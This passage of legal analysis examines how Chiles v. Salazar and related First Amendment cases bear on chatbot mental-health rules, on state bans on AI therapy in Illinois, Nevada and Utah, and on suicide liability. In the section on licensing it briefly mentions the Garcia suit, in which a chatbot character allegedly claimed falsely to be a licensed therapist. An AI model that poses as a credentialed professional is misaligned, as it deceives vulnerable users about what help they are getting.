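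The clinic notice fit neither exception. It described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, including abortion, a controversial subject. It also wasn't tied to any medical procedure, because clinics had to give it to every client. The notice for unlicensed centers failed even if *Zauderer* applied, because California had not shown that women mistook the centers for medical practices and the state's script was too burdensome. Thomas added that he was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible," a phrase that states defending chatbot notices are likely to quote.

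### Colorado's law and Kaley Chiles

Thomas had left open whether a state could justify special treatment for professional speech, and Colorado tried to do so in *Chiles*. Its 2019 law bars licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors. The law defines conversion therapy as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior or reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly permits counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Anyone may complain to a state board, which can fine counselors, put them on probation or take away their licenses.

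Colorado's reasons were similar to those behind the chatbot laws. The state pointed to a mental health crisis among teenagers and to evidence associating conversion therapy with depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor who only talks with her clients, prescribing nothing and using no physical techniques. She says she starts from each client's own goals. Some clients are content with their sexuality and want help with family or social problems, while others want to reduce attractions they don't welcome. She challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations and did not object to a ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. This as-applied challenge avoided the difficulties of the facial challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

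The trial judge and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law. They reasoned that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so it needed to pass only rational-basis review. Other appeals courts had disagreed about similar laws.

### Why talk therapy is speech

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the eight-justice majority, began with the fact that all Chiles does is talk. Colorado called this talk a treatment, but he answered that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by renaming it.

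He relied on two precedents. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had used a law against disturbing the peace to convict a man whose jacket bore a vulgar slogan about the draft. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government had applied a federal ban on material support for terrorist groups to people who wanted to teach such groups about international law. Both laws mostly dealt with conduct, but it mattered to the Supreme Court that words had triggered them in these cases. The government still won *Holder*, so this reasoning determines how closely a court examines a law but does not guarantee that the speaker will win.

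As a fallback, Colorado argued that its law restricted speech incident to conduct. Gorsuch read that doctrine narrowly. It covers laws that restrict speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, only because the speech is integral to something unlawful, and laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a ban on outdoor fires that stops a protester from burning a flag. Whether the law mostly covers conduct is not the test. Colorado's law fit neither category. Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change their own behavior, and the state conceded that life coaches could lawfully give them the same advice.

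Chiles makes it harder to defend a rule about a chatbot's replies as a rule about conduct. A ban on certain replies to a despairing adult covers only words, whereas Colorado could point to electric shocks as conduct that its law covered.

### Why the law was viewpoint-based

Gorsuch then found that Colorado's law restricted a viewpoint, not just a subject. Colorado did not dispute that Chiles could help a gay client who wanted to accept his orientation but not one who wanted to change it. She remained free to criticize the law, publish her opinions and refer clients to someone without a license, but Gorsuch considered this insufficient because she still could not express a disfavored view to a client who wanted to hear it. He wrote that neither rational-basis review nor intermediate scrutiny was enough for such a law.

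### Licensing, informed consent and malpractice

Colorado also argued that states have traditionally been able to forbid substandard care, even when the care consists of words. Gorsuch thought this argument far too general, because it would let a state censor almost anything it considered bad advice. He then rejected each of the three traditions that Colorado cited.

On licensing, he noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently passed only in 1976. Licensing laws had also traditionally set qualifications rather than told qualified people what to think. Informed-consent rules did not help Colorado because they accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's permission. They also usually require doctors to state facts, whereas Colorado wanted to silence an opinion.

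Colorado's closest analogy was malpractice law, under which a patient who sues must prove that the professional injured them by breaching a duty of care. Gorsuch wrote that such demanding proof can leave enough room for protected speech. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to unorthodox treatment. Colorado's board, by contrast, could punish Chiles without evidence that she had hurt anyone, and her clients' consent was no defense.

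The same contrast could matter a great deal for chatbots. A state that fines an operator for every forbidden reply acts much like Colorado, while a family that must prove a chatbot's replies caused a death is closer to a malpractice plaintiff. But *Chiles* does not make such suits immune from the First Amendment. At the Supreme Court argument in October 2025, Chiles's lawyer, James Campbell, said only that the elements of malpractice are "generally sufficient" to protect speech. Hashim Mooppan, arguing for the federal government in support of Chiles, acknowledged that it was a "tougher question" how the malpractice tradition applies to treatment that consists only of talk.

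Finally, Gorsuch noted that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. Under Colorado's theory, he argued, a law from that period forbidding counselors to affirm gay clients would probably have been upheld. Colorado's lawyer, Shannon Stevenson, had accepted that conclusion at oral argument.

### What the lower courts must decide

The Supreme Court held that the lower courts had failed to apply "sufficiently rigorous" scrutiny and sent the case back to them without striking down the law. Howe (2026) reported in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the lower courts must now use strict scrutiny and that the justices strongly hinted the law would fail.

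Colorado's main difficulty may be its evidence. Mooppan argued that none of the state's studies looked separately at minors whom licensed therapists treated with talk alone. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary *Chiles v. Salazar* suggests that Colorado could put more weight on children's immaturity, which Gorsuch barely discussed, but concedes that this will not save a law that courts regard as viewpoint-based.

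### Justice Kagan's concurrence

Justice Elena Kagan joined Gorsuch's opinion and wrote a short concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. Both justices had dissented in *NIFLA*. Kagan called Colorado's law a textbook case of viewpoint discrimination and said that a law forbidding therapists to affirm gay or transgender minors would be just as suspect. But she wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would "raise a different and more difficult question."

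Kagan began with the purpose of strict scrutiny. Courts distrust content-based laws because a government may use them to suppress ideas it dislikes. She argued that the Court has often reviewed such laws less strictly where that danger is not realistic. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), for example, the justices upheld a content-based limit on trademarks without applying strict scrutiny. Medical care usually involves talking, so rules about care will often refer to what someone says, and many of those rules may pose little risk of censorship. Kagan left the question of how to review such rules for a later case.

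A legislature could read the concurrence almost as drafting advice. A ban on describing methods of suicide applies equally to a chatbot that condemns suicide and one that defends it. So does a rule requiring a crisis number whenever a user mentions suicide, if the chatbot can still say what it likes alongside the number. An operator could still object to the crisis-number rule as compelled speech.

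Only two justices signed Kagan's concurrence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, would presumably also accept less than strict scrutiny for many neutral health rules, bringing the total to three. The other six joined only Gorsuch's opinion, which treats strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws. Kagan was also writing about "doctors' and counselors' offices." Her concern about suppressing ideas could apply equally well to a general chatbot, but her point that medical care is already pervasively regulated could not.

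### Justice Jackson's dissent

Jackson agreed that Colorado's law restricts Chiles's speech and favors one viewpoint, but she denied that strict scrutiny therefore applies. In her view, a court should consider the state's aim. If the state is regulating medical treatment and affects a provider's speech only as a consequence, the restriction is incidental, even when the treatment consists entirely of words. Colorado had banned one treatment in all its forms because the medical profession considered it ineffective and harmful. A state may forbid doctors to prescribe a particular drug for a particular purpose, and she saw no good reason why it should lose that power when the treatment is speech.

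Jackson confined this argument to what she called professional medical speech, meaning speech by a medical professional within a relationship with a patient, on a matter within the profession's expertise, and in order to provide care. This covers a therapist treating a child, whose family has come for competent care rather than a debate. It does not cover a therapist who praises conversion therapy in a lecture, which has full First Amendment protection. Patients cannot easily judge competing medical theories, so Jackson thought their interest as listeners extended only to treatments within the accepted standard of care.

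Jackson also argued that medical standards always favor some views over others. For example, a state can forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and it could require doctors to discourage smoking. She thought courts could still detect when a state was using medicine as a pretext, for instance if its rule departed sharply from what the profession believed. Kagan replied that this reasoning eliminated the settled distinction between regulating a subject and regulating an opinion, and that some of the laws Jackson thought were at risk were neutral.

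Jackson warned that talk therapy, and other treatment that depends on what a practitioner says, might become "effectively unregulatable," whether through licensing, malpractice suits or any other means. Kansas forbids counselors from treating clients cruelly, and Alaska can discipline incompetent ones. She asked how such rules could survive when the cruelty or incompetence consisted of words, and wrote that "no one knows what will happen now."

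If she is right, the consequences would be greatest for chatbots, because they can't prescribe drugs or perform operations, so any treatment they offer is only speech. The majority would presumably answer that malpractice suits remain available, but that answer depends on there being a professional with a recognized duty to a patient. Whether the operator of a general assistant has such a duty is disputed.

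### A rule against encouraging suicide

Under the reasoning in *Chiles*, a state law that allowed a chatbot to discourage suicide but not to encourage it would probably be viewpoint-based, much like Colorado's law, which let counselors affirm a client's identity but not help change it. Jackson used almost the same example to show that medical rules are "inherently viewpoint based," and no one in the majority explained why she was wrong. *NIFLA* further weakens the state's position because Thomas named assisted suicide there as a subject of good-faith disagreement.

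A viewpoint-based rule can still survive, and the justices explored how Colorado's might. At the Supreme Court argument, Kagan asked Mooppan about imaginary therapists who treated suicidal patients by daring them to kill themselves. He said strict scrutiny would apply to a categorical ban, but the state could satisfy it because the speech would have no redeeming value and its harm might be so obvious that the state would not even need a study. Kagan worried that relying on intuition here would weaken strict scrutiny elsewhere, since the Court had insisted on scientific proof of causation in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case.

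Gorsuch suggested a different route, saying that convictions for counseling or encouraging suicide had existed "for hundreds of years." A state with that kind of specific tradition behind it, which he later found missing in *Chiles*, might avoid strict scrutiny altogether. Mooppan agreed that a state could make the argument but thought it tricky because suicide itself is no longer a crime. Gorsuch pointed out that assisting a suicide is still illegal in most states, so a state could say that the forbidden words are integral to that offense. These exchanges at a hearing are not law, but they show that even the lawyers for Chiles's side did not expect courts to strike down a ban on urging suicidal people to die.

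Whether a law survives would depend largely on its wording. A rule against urging a user to commit suicide after that user has disclosed suicidal thoughts would probably be upheld. A rule against "validating" or "normalizing" suicidal thoughts would be much harder to defend. When the adult in the late-night example writes that life is no longer worth living, a chatbot might reply that many people have had that thought and that it is nothing to be ashamed of. A regulator could call this validation, but a good counselor might say the same thing. The rule would also cover a chatbot that explained the case for medically assisted death to a philosophy student. In both situations the state would be suppressing an opinion without showing that it puts anyone in danger.

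### Whether the lack of a license matters

The lack of a professional license for chatbots weakens a state's case for controlling what they say, because Colorado's whole defense depended on the special position of licensed professionals. Stevenson told the justices that patients are vulnerable, that licensed providers have a duty to act in their interest, and that people expect less from a life coach. When Thomas asked whether the same words from a non-therapist would be protected, she said she thought they would. A chatbot operator can quote that answer and argue that its product is at most a life coach.

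Jackson's dissent, the opinion most favorable to regulation, would not help the state much either, because a general assistant that answers a message about despair is not a medical professional and has no patient. The state would need some other reason for controlling the reply.

A chatbot's lack of a license is more helpful to a state that wants to control what the chatbot claims to be. Gorsuch accepted that licensing laws traditionally ensure that practitioners are qualified. A rule that psychotherapy requires a license, and that software can't hold one, governs who may practice. States that restrict AI therapy, such as Illinois and Nevada, will probably rely on that part of the opinion. A ban on falsely claiming to be a licensed therapist, as one of the characters in *Garcia* allegedly did, is even safer from a First Amendment challenge, because fraud is among the historic exceptions Gorsuch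 listed.

The argument about qualifications is weaker when a chatbot never claimed to be a therapist. To enforce a licensing rule against it, the state has to decide which conversations count as therapy, and it can do that only by looking at what the chatbot said. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court also warned states against using a licensing requirement to reduce protection for speech.

### If model output is not speech

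The dispute in *Chiles* was over whether calling a counselor's spoken words treatment changed their First Amendment protection. Nobody doubted that the words were speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's words are anyone's speech. If a court decides they are not, *Chiles* will help the operator very little, because there will be no speech for the state to relabel as treatment.

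States and chatbot operators can both find support in Gorsuch's language. He wrote of the right of every "individual" and every "American" to speak, which helps a state argue that the First Amendment protects people, not programs. He also defended a free marketplace of ideas as the best way to discover truth, which supports the argument that users have a right to receive chatbot output whoever produced it. He mentioned several times that Chiles's clients wanted to have these conversations. But his reasoning depends mainly on the speaker's freedom, so an operator that relies only on its users' rights will have to persuade a court to extend *Chiles*, not just apply it.

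Even then, *Chiles* would apply to fixed notices that an operator's staff write. A state could not turn these notices from speech into conduct by calling them a design feature.

### Broad and narrow readings

NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* reads the decision as broadly as possible. The trade group argues that states can no longer defend limits on AI recommendations as rules about business conduct. It also sees *Chiles* as a warning against bills that would rely on expert consensus to require AI disclosures or prohibit certain outputs.

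Some critics of the decision also read it broadly. M. Gregg Bloche, a professor of health law at Georgetown, argued in *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that Gorsuch claimed to decide a narrow question but cast doubt on professional standards generally. Doctors who tell patients that vaccines cause autism, for example, may now invoke the First Amendment against licensing boards and injured patients.

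The more restrained Yale Journal on Regulation commentary says *Chiles* largely bars content-based rules for talk therapy but appears to leave intact malpractice suits and case-by-case discipline of therapists who harm particular patients. It explains that a general rule often covers speech that doesn't cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, while an individual case depends on what happened to one person.

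The narrower reading fits the opinion better. Gorsuch called the question narrow, decided it only for Chiles's own counseling, and expressly distinguished malpractice. The opinion firmly supports NetChoice's claim that states can't avoid scrutiny by calling speech conduct. NetChoice's argument about required disclosures is much less convincing, because Gorsuch repeated the exception for factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech. Its claim that the decision settles the status of AI output is even weaker. NetChoice quotes his statement that the Constitution protects "the right of all" to speak freely, but that passage compared licensed professionals with other people.

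### xAI v. Weiser and RealPage v. James

Companies quickly used the argument in other fields. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, nine days after the decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI challenged a 2024 law that required developers and users of certain AI systems to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) explains that xAI called the law content-based because it covered AI output about jobs, credit and housing but not about subjects such as protein folding. xAI also called the law viewpoint-based because it exempted systems that people use to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This second argument follows *Chiles*, in which a state forbids something but permits the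 version it prefers.

The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and all parties asked for a pause because Colorado's legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed and protected companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. HR Dive reported that the order gave xAI 28 days after any new law or implementing rules to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. In May Colorado repealed the provisions on algorithmic discrimination, which left the future of the suit uncertain.

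*RealPage v. James* is more relevant to chatbots because it concerns software that gives advice. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. New York banned such tools in 2025, and the company sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, that November, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. Three days after *Chiles*, RealPage told the court that the decision makes laws about advice content-based and defeats New York's claim that its law regulates conduct. New York replied that *Chiles* leaves room for laws on speech that is integral to unlawful conduct. Conspiring to fix rents is illegal, while the counseling that Chiles offers generally is not.

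If the court accepts New York's distinction, states will be able to regulate some software advice without strict scrutiny. That would help them act against a chatbot that coached a user through a fraud, but it would help less in the case of the despairing adult, who is not planning anything illegal, unless the state could connect the chatbot's words to the crime of assisting a suicide.

Graves and colleagues also describe a case outside technology, in which Shasta County, California, is using *Chiles* to challenge a state law that bars public employers from discouraging union membership. As of July 15, 2026, the Shasta County appeal and RealPage's request for an injunction were pending, and the xAI case was still on hold.

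## Bans on AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed their laws on AI therapy in 2025, before the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*. Illinois and Nevada prohibit therapy by chatbot, while Utah allows it under certain conditions. The phrase "ban on AI therapists", which news reports tend to use for all such laws, can describe three different rules. A state can forbid a company to call its chatbot a therapist, require a license for anyone who provides therapy, or forbid the chatbot to have a therapeutic conversation at all. A ban on false titles is easy to defend, a license requirement is harder, and a ban on the conversation itself is very hard to defend after *Chiles*.

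### What the three statutes prohibit

The Illinois *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy to include any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. A state agency can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

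The act also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and client records, but they can't let it detect clients' emotions or take part in "therapeutic communication" with them. That term includes offering empathy or reassurance to a distressed person in a clinical or professional setting. It appears only in the rules for licensed professionals, so it doesn't create a general ban on sympathetic chatbots. The restriction on technology companies uses the broader word "therapy."

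Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, signed the state's law on June 5, 2025, and it took effect on July 1, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care, or that a system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. It separately bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Self-help products are exempt if they don't purport to provide professional care.

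Utah's law is much narrower. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, apply to a generative AI system only if it has conversations like those between a therapist and a client, and either the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law excludes scripted tools such as guided meditations. Suppliers must tell users that the chatbot is not human and label any advertisements in the conversation. They may not use what people type to target advertising, and with narrow exceptions they may not sell or share users' messages or health information. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

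Utah also offers suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of practicing without a license or of unprofessional conduct. To use it, a supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot, how the supplier responds to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the chatbot is tested, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that it is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. A chatbot might therefore be practicing therapy unlawfully in Utah, but the defense gives its supplier a way to keep it on the market.

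### Calling a chatbot a therapist

Much of the case for these laws is about deception. Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois legislator who backed that state's act, compared AI therapy to having stomach pain diagnosed by someone only pretending to have medical training, or by "some chatbot imitating a real doctor" (Illinois House Democrats, *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill*, 2025).

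That is a good argument for banning false claims, and the First Amendment poses little obstacle because it does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. If an operator advertises its chatbot as a licensed psychologist, a state can punish that false claim without deciding whether the chatbot's other output is speech or whether it helped anyone.

But Nevada's rule covers more than false credentials. Suppose a company ran a careful trial, found that its chatbot relieved depression, and advertised the result. The advertisement would be true, but it would arguably imply that the system can provide professional care, because Nevada defines such care to include services that licensed providers typically offer to treat mental illness. Nevada would then have to satisfy the rest of the *Central Hudson* test. The company could argue that a prominent disclaimer saying no licensed professional is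 involved would prevent confusion while letting consumers learn about the trial. I would be surprised if a total ban on accurate claims survived that argument.

Outside advertising, even a rule about professional titles can violate the First Amendment. In *Serafine v. Branaman* (2016), a candidate for the Texas Senate called herself a psychologist on her campaign website without a license. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that the state could not apply its title rule to her campaign speech. The situation is similar when a user asks a chatbot to play a therapist in a short story, since nobody is selling anything or being fooled. Nevada's law may not apply to the operator in that case, because it covers a chatbot's own statements only if the operator "knowingly" caused or programmed them.

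A different precedent applies to Utah's data rules. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors but let many others use the same records. The Court suggested that a broad privacy rule with a few well-justified exceptions would have been easier to defend. Utah's ban on selling or sharing users' messages looks more like that kind of rule, so courts will probably uphold it. The limit on targeted advertising is somewhat more vulnerable because, like Vermont's law, it singles out marketing.

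### Licenses for people who only give advice

*Chiles* did not decide whether a state can require a license from someone whose only service is talking. Before that decision, federal appeals courts had given three different answers in cases about surveying, veterinary medicine and law.

The surveying case, *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024), came from North Carolina. Michael Jones, a drone photographer, wanted to sell aerial images with basic location data. The state considered this surveying, which requires a license. According to his lawyers, even adding a scale bar to a photograph could break the law. The Fourth Circuit upheld the rule as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The judges considered whether the speech had economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it took place in a traditionally public space, and whether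 the state was trying to silence unpopular opinions. They applied a looser form of intermediate scrutiny.

In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for Ronald Hines, a licensed Texas veterinarian who advised pet owners online about animals he had not physically examined, which the state prohibited. The court reasoned that Texas punished him for telling owners what he thought, not for reading their animals' medical records, so the rule regulated speech. It failed even intermediate scrutiny. But the case concerned how a qualified professional may give advice, so it offers less guidance on whether an unqualified speaker may give it.

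The New York case is the closest to AI therapy. Debt collectors there sue so many people that the state created a one-page check-box form, yet 70 to 90 percent of defendants never appear and lose by default. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to give free advice on filling out the form. One of them was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. State law allows only lawyers to give legal advice to a particular client.

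In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed with the volunteers that this restricted speech. New York had argued that practicing law means applying legal knowledge to a client's facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The court replied that the state would presumably not pursue people who worked out legal advice without sharing it.

They nevertheless held that the rule was content-neutral and had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. It applies equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, and anyone may publish a general guide. The court relied on its 2023 decision in *Brokamp v. James*, which had upheld New York's license requirement for mental health counselors because it applied only to speech with "a particular purpose, focus, and circumstance." That circuit therefore already treated a license requirement for talk therapy as content-neutral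 before *Chiles*.

### What became of these cases after Chiles

The Supreme Court declined to hear all three cases in the spring of 2026. It turned down Upsolve on March 30, the day before it decided *Chiles* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). On April 20 it turned down Texas's petition in the veterinary case (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Certiorari In Dispute Over Texas Internet Veterinary Practice*, 2026). It also turned down Jones and a California mapping company that day, according to Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents many such challengers. These refusals set no precedent and left in place decisions that are hard to reconcile.

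*Chiles* weakened the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in the drone case most. Jones asked the justices to reconsider, and his lawyers' *Petition for Rehearing* (Guidry, Gedge and Knight, 2026) compares the Fourth Circuit's factors with *Chiles*. Talk therapy has health consequences and takes place in private, so two of the three factors would have favored Colorado, but Colorado lost. The Fourth Circuit had also cited an earlier decision upholding a conversion therapy ban, and *Chiles* rejected that decision. The petition is advocacy, but its comparison is convincing. The petition was still pending in mid-June, according to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

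North Carolina's lawyers made a better argument, that the law targets who may act as a surveyor and "not what they must say," as quoted in the Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner's licensing dispute*. This argument fits the passage in *Chiles* that accepted rules about qualifications, and it does not depend on treating speech as conduct.

The Second Circuit's approach has held up better. It treated advice as speech, as *Chiles* later did, and *Chiles* did not reject its conclusion that a license rule can be content-neutral. Its weakness is that enforcement still depends on what the adviser says. Guidry and colleagues list two other questions that *Chiles* left open. One is whether licensing has a long enough history to be exempt from the ordinary tests, which would be difficult to show for counselors. The other is Justice Kagan's question about content-based rules that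 favor no viewpoint.

Lower courts have begun to apply *Chiles* to therapy licenses. According to the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), a federal court relied on the *Chiles* reasoning that talk therapy is protected speech in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* on June 24, 2026. NASW worries about the effect on professional standards.

A federal challenge to Illinois's law would fall under the Seventh Circuit, which ruled against Indiana in a licensing case in August 2025. Lauren Richwine, a "death doula," advises people on end-of-life plans, and Indiana told her to close her business unless she obtained funeral licenses. In *Lauren Richwine v. Kathleen Matuszak*, the court found that the law failed even intermediate scrutiny as applied to her (Rovner, 2025). The case ended in June 2026 with a court-approved settlement in her favor (Institute for Justice, 2026). Illinois can answer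 that a therapist's training is highly relevant to therapy, unlike a funeral director's training, which had little to do with Richwine's work.

Nevada is in the Ninth Circuit, which upheld California's license requirement for psychoanalysts in 2000. The court reasoned that psychoanalysis is treatment rather than speech, and that the requirement was content-neutral anyway. Only the second reason is of much use after *Chiles*.

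### A license that software cannot get

Upsolve's case went back to a trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, who ruled for New York in March 2026. His opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), contains probably the best recent statement of what a license is for. Lawyers must study law, pass examinations and show good character. These requirements protect clients from advisers who are incompetent, have a conflict of interest or would encourage a client to mislead the court. Upsolve promised that its volunteers would give reliable advice, but Kaplan thought this was irrelevant because the state may regulate the general situation in which people facing a lawsuit rely on advice about their own case, without testing each adviser's promise.

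Supporters of the AI laws make much the same argument. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers objected to products that offered therapy "without credentials, oversight, or accountability." A therapist has supervised experience with people in crisis and can lose a career by mishandling one, but a chatbot has no license for a board to revoke.

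But Kaplan upheld New York's rule partly because anyone may give legal advice after qualifying, which he said made it a restriction rather than an outright prohibition. Upsolve's volunteers could avoid the full requirement by completing two semesters of law school and working in an approved program under a lawyer. He contrasted the rule with the Massachusetts law that the Supreme Court struck down in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which kept nearly everyone from speaking within 35 feet of an abortion clinic entrance.

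A chatbot can't qualify for a license, because it can't earn a degree or sit for a state examination. Its operator can't solve the problem by hiring a psychologist to supervise it, because Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, and Nevada forbids them to use AI in providing care directly to a patient. The license requirements in both states therefore amount to a complete ban on AI therapy. This makes their laws more like the Massachusetts law in *McCullen* than the New York law in *Upsolve*, and it is the main reason to doubt that a court would simply extend *Upsolve* to AI therapy.

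Illinois's law also has a neutrality problem. It exempts religious counseling only if the counseling is "explicitly faith-based," so a minister who comforts a depressed parishioner with scripture is exempt, but a secular adviser who offers similar comfort may not be. The state reasonably wants to avoid licensing clergy, but the exemption makes the law depend partly on what the adviser says. The Second Circuit described no comparable feature in New York's rule on legal advice.

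### The evidence from Therabot

Whether a complete ban burdens more speech than necessary depends partly on whether chatbots can help. The best-known evidence is a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. Heinz and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 access to Therabot for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

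After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The difference persisted at eight weeks and was large by the standards of such research. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

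An operator would cite the trial to show that Illinois and Nevada prohibit something that can relieve suffering. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The trial's comparison with a waiting list was realistic in one respect, because many people who want therapy can't afford it or can't find a therapist, and may get no help without a chatbot.

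The states can cite the same trial. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it did not show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. Staff also reviewed the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Those are small numbers for a month of conversations with 106 people, but a commercial product with millions of users might have nobody reviewing its messages. The trial also tested a system that specialists designed for treatment, so its results give a court little evidence about a romance app or a general assistant.

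This evidence therefore supports supervision better than it supports either a ban or a free market. It weakens the case for the Illinois and Nevada laws, which prohibit even supervised AI therapy. Utah's safety policy, which involves therapists, testing and plans for acute risk, is close to what the Dartmouth team did, and a challenger could offer it as proof that a less restrictive law is workable. That would be a powerful argument under strict scrutiny, but the states would have more latitude under intermediate scrutiny. Kaplan conceded that New York could have required less training but deferred to the legislature's choice without asking the state for evidence. Other judges were less deferential in *Hines* and *Richwine*, which the states lost.

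The argument about accountability is also weaker for companies than for individual volunteers. A state can fine an operator, make it withdraw a product or let injured users sue, all without requiring a license. The argument about judgment is stronger, because a fine after a death does not help the person who died. If the states could show that unsupervised chatbots regularly miss signs of danger that a trained therapist would notice, a rule requiring human supervision would be fairly easy to defend. A rule that forbids chatbots to treat anyone even with supervision would need a separate justification.

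### When support becomes therapy

None of the three laws explicitly bans sympathetic conversation, but regulators could interpret "therapy" so broadly that the laws have that effect. In the late-night example, a general assistant might ask the user what has happened, suggest calling a friend, and recommend getting some sleep. In Illinois, an official could call this a service to "improve" the user's mental health. The self-help exemption might not apply, since it covers "materials" and "resources," words that fit a book better than a conversation.

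If Illinois punished that reply, it would be punishing ordinary kindness because of its subject. *Chiles* would then apply directly, provided the chatbot's output is speech. The Fifth Circuit faced the same problem in *Serafine* and struck down part of Texas's definition of practicing psychology because it covered personal advice about emotional problems in almost any setting. An Illinois court could avoid the problem by reading "therapy" to mean a service the operator offers as treatment. That reading would exclude the general assistant and limit the dispute to products such as Therabot.

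Nevada's wording is safer here, because a general assistant is not "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. But it gives operators a reason not to train their assistants to respond well to suicidal users. Nevada's definition of professional care includes preventing mental illness as well as treating it, so an operator that hires psychologists for this training brings its product closer to the prohibited category. Nevada could remove this incentive by exempting crisis responses, which the companion chatbot laws in other states require.

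## Liability for words that lead to a suicide: from State v. Melchert-Dinkel to the suits against OpenAI

Illinois and Nevada can fine a company for offering AI therapy even if nobody is harmed. Most lawsuits over chatbots and suicide begin after someone has died and a family or a state blames the chatbot's words. Courts have judged similar claims about human speakers, in two prosecutions of people who urged others to kill themselves and in older civil suits over songs and books.

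### Encouragement and assistance in State v. Melchert-Dinkel

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed as a depressed young nurse on websites about suicide. He befriended Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada, urged them to kill themselves and falsely said he would die too. Drybrough died in 2005 and Kajouji in 2008. Minnesota law at the time made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person in suicide, and a trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging both.

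In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (FindLaw). The state had argued that the First Amendment did not protect his words because they were integral to a crime. The court replied that suicide was legal in Minnesota, England and Canada, and that no exception covers speech integral to conduct that is harmful but legal. Assisting a suicide was a crime, but the statute did not require physical help, so the state was effectively arguing that the words were criminal because the statute banned them. The state's fraud argument also failed, partly because Melchert-Dinkel had gained nothing of value from his lies.

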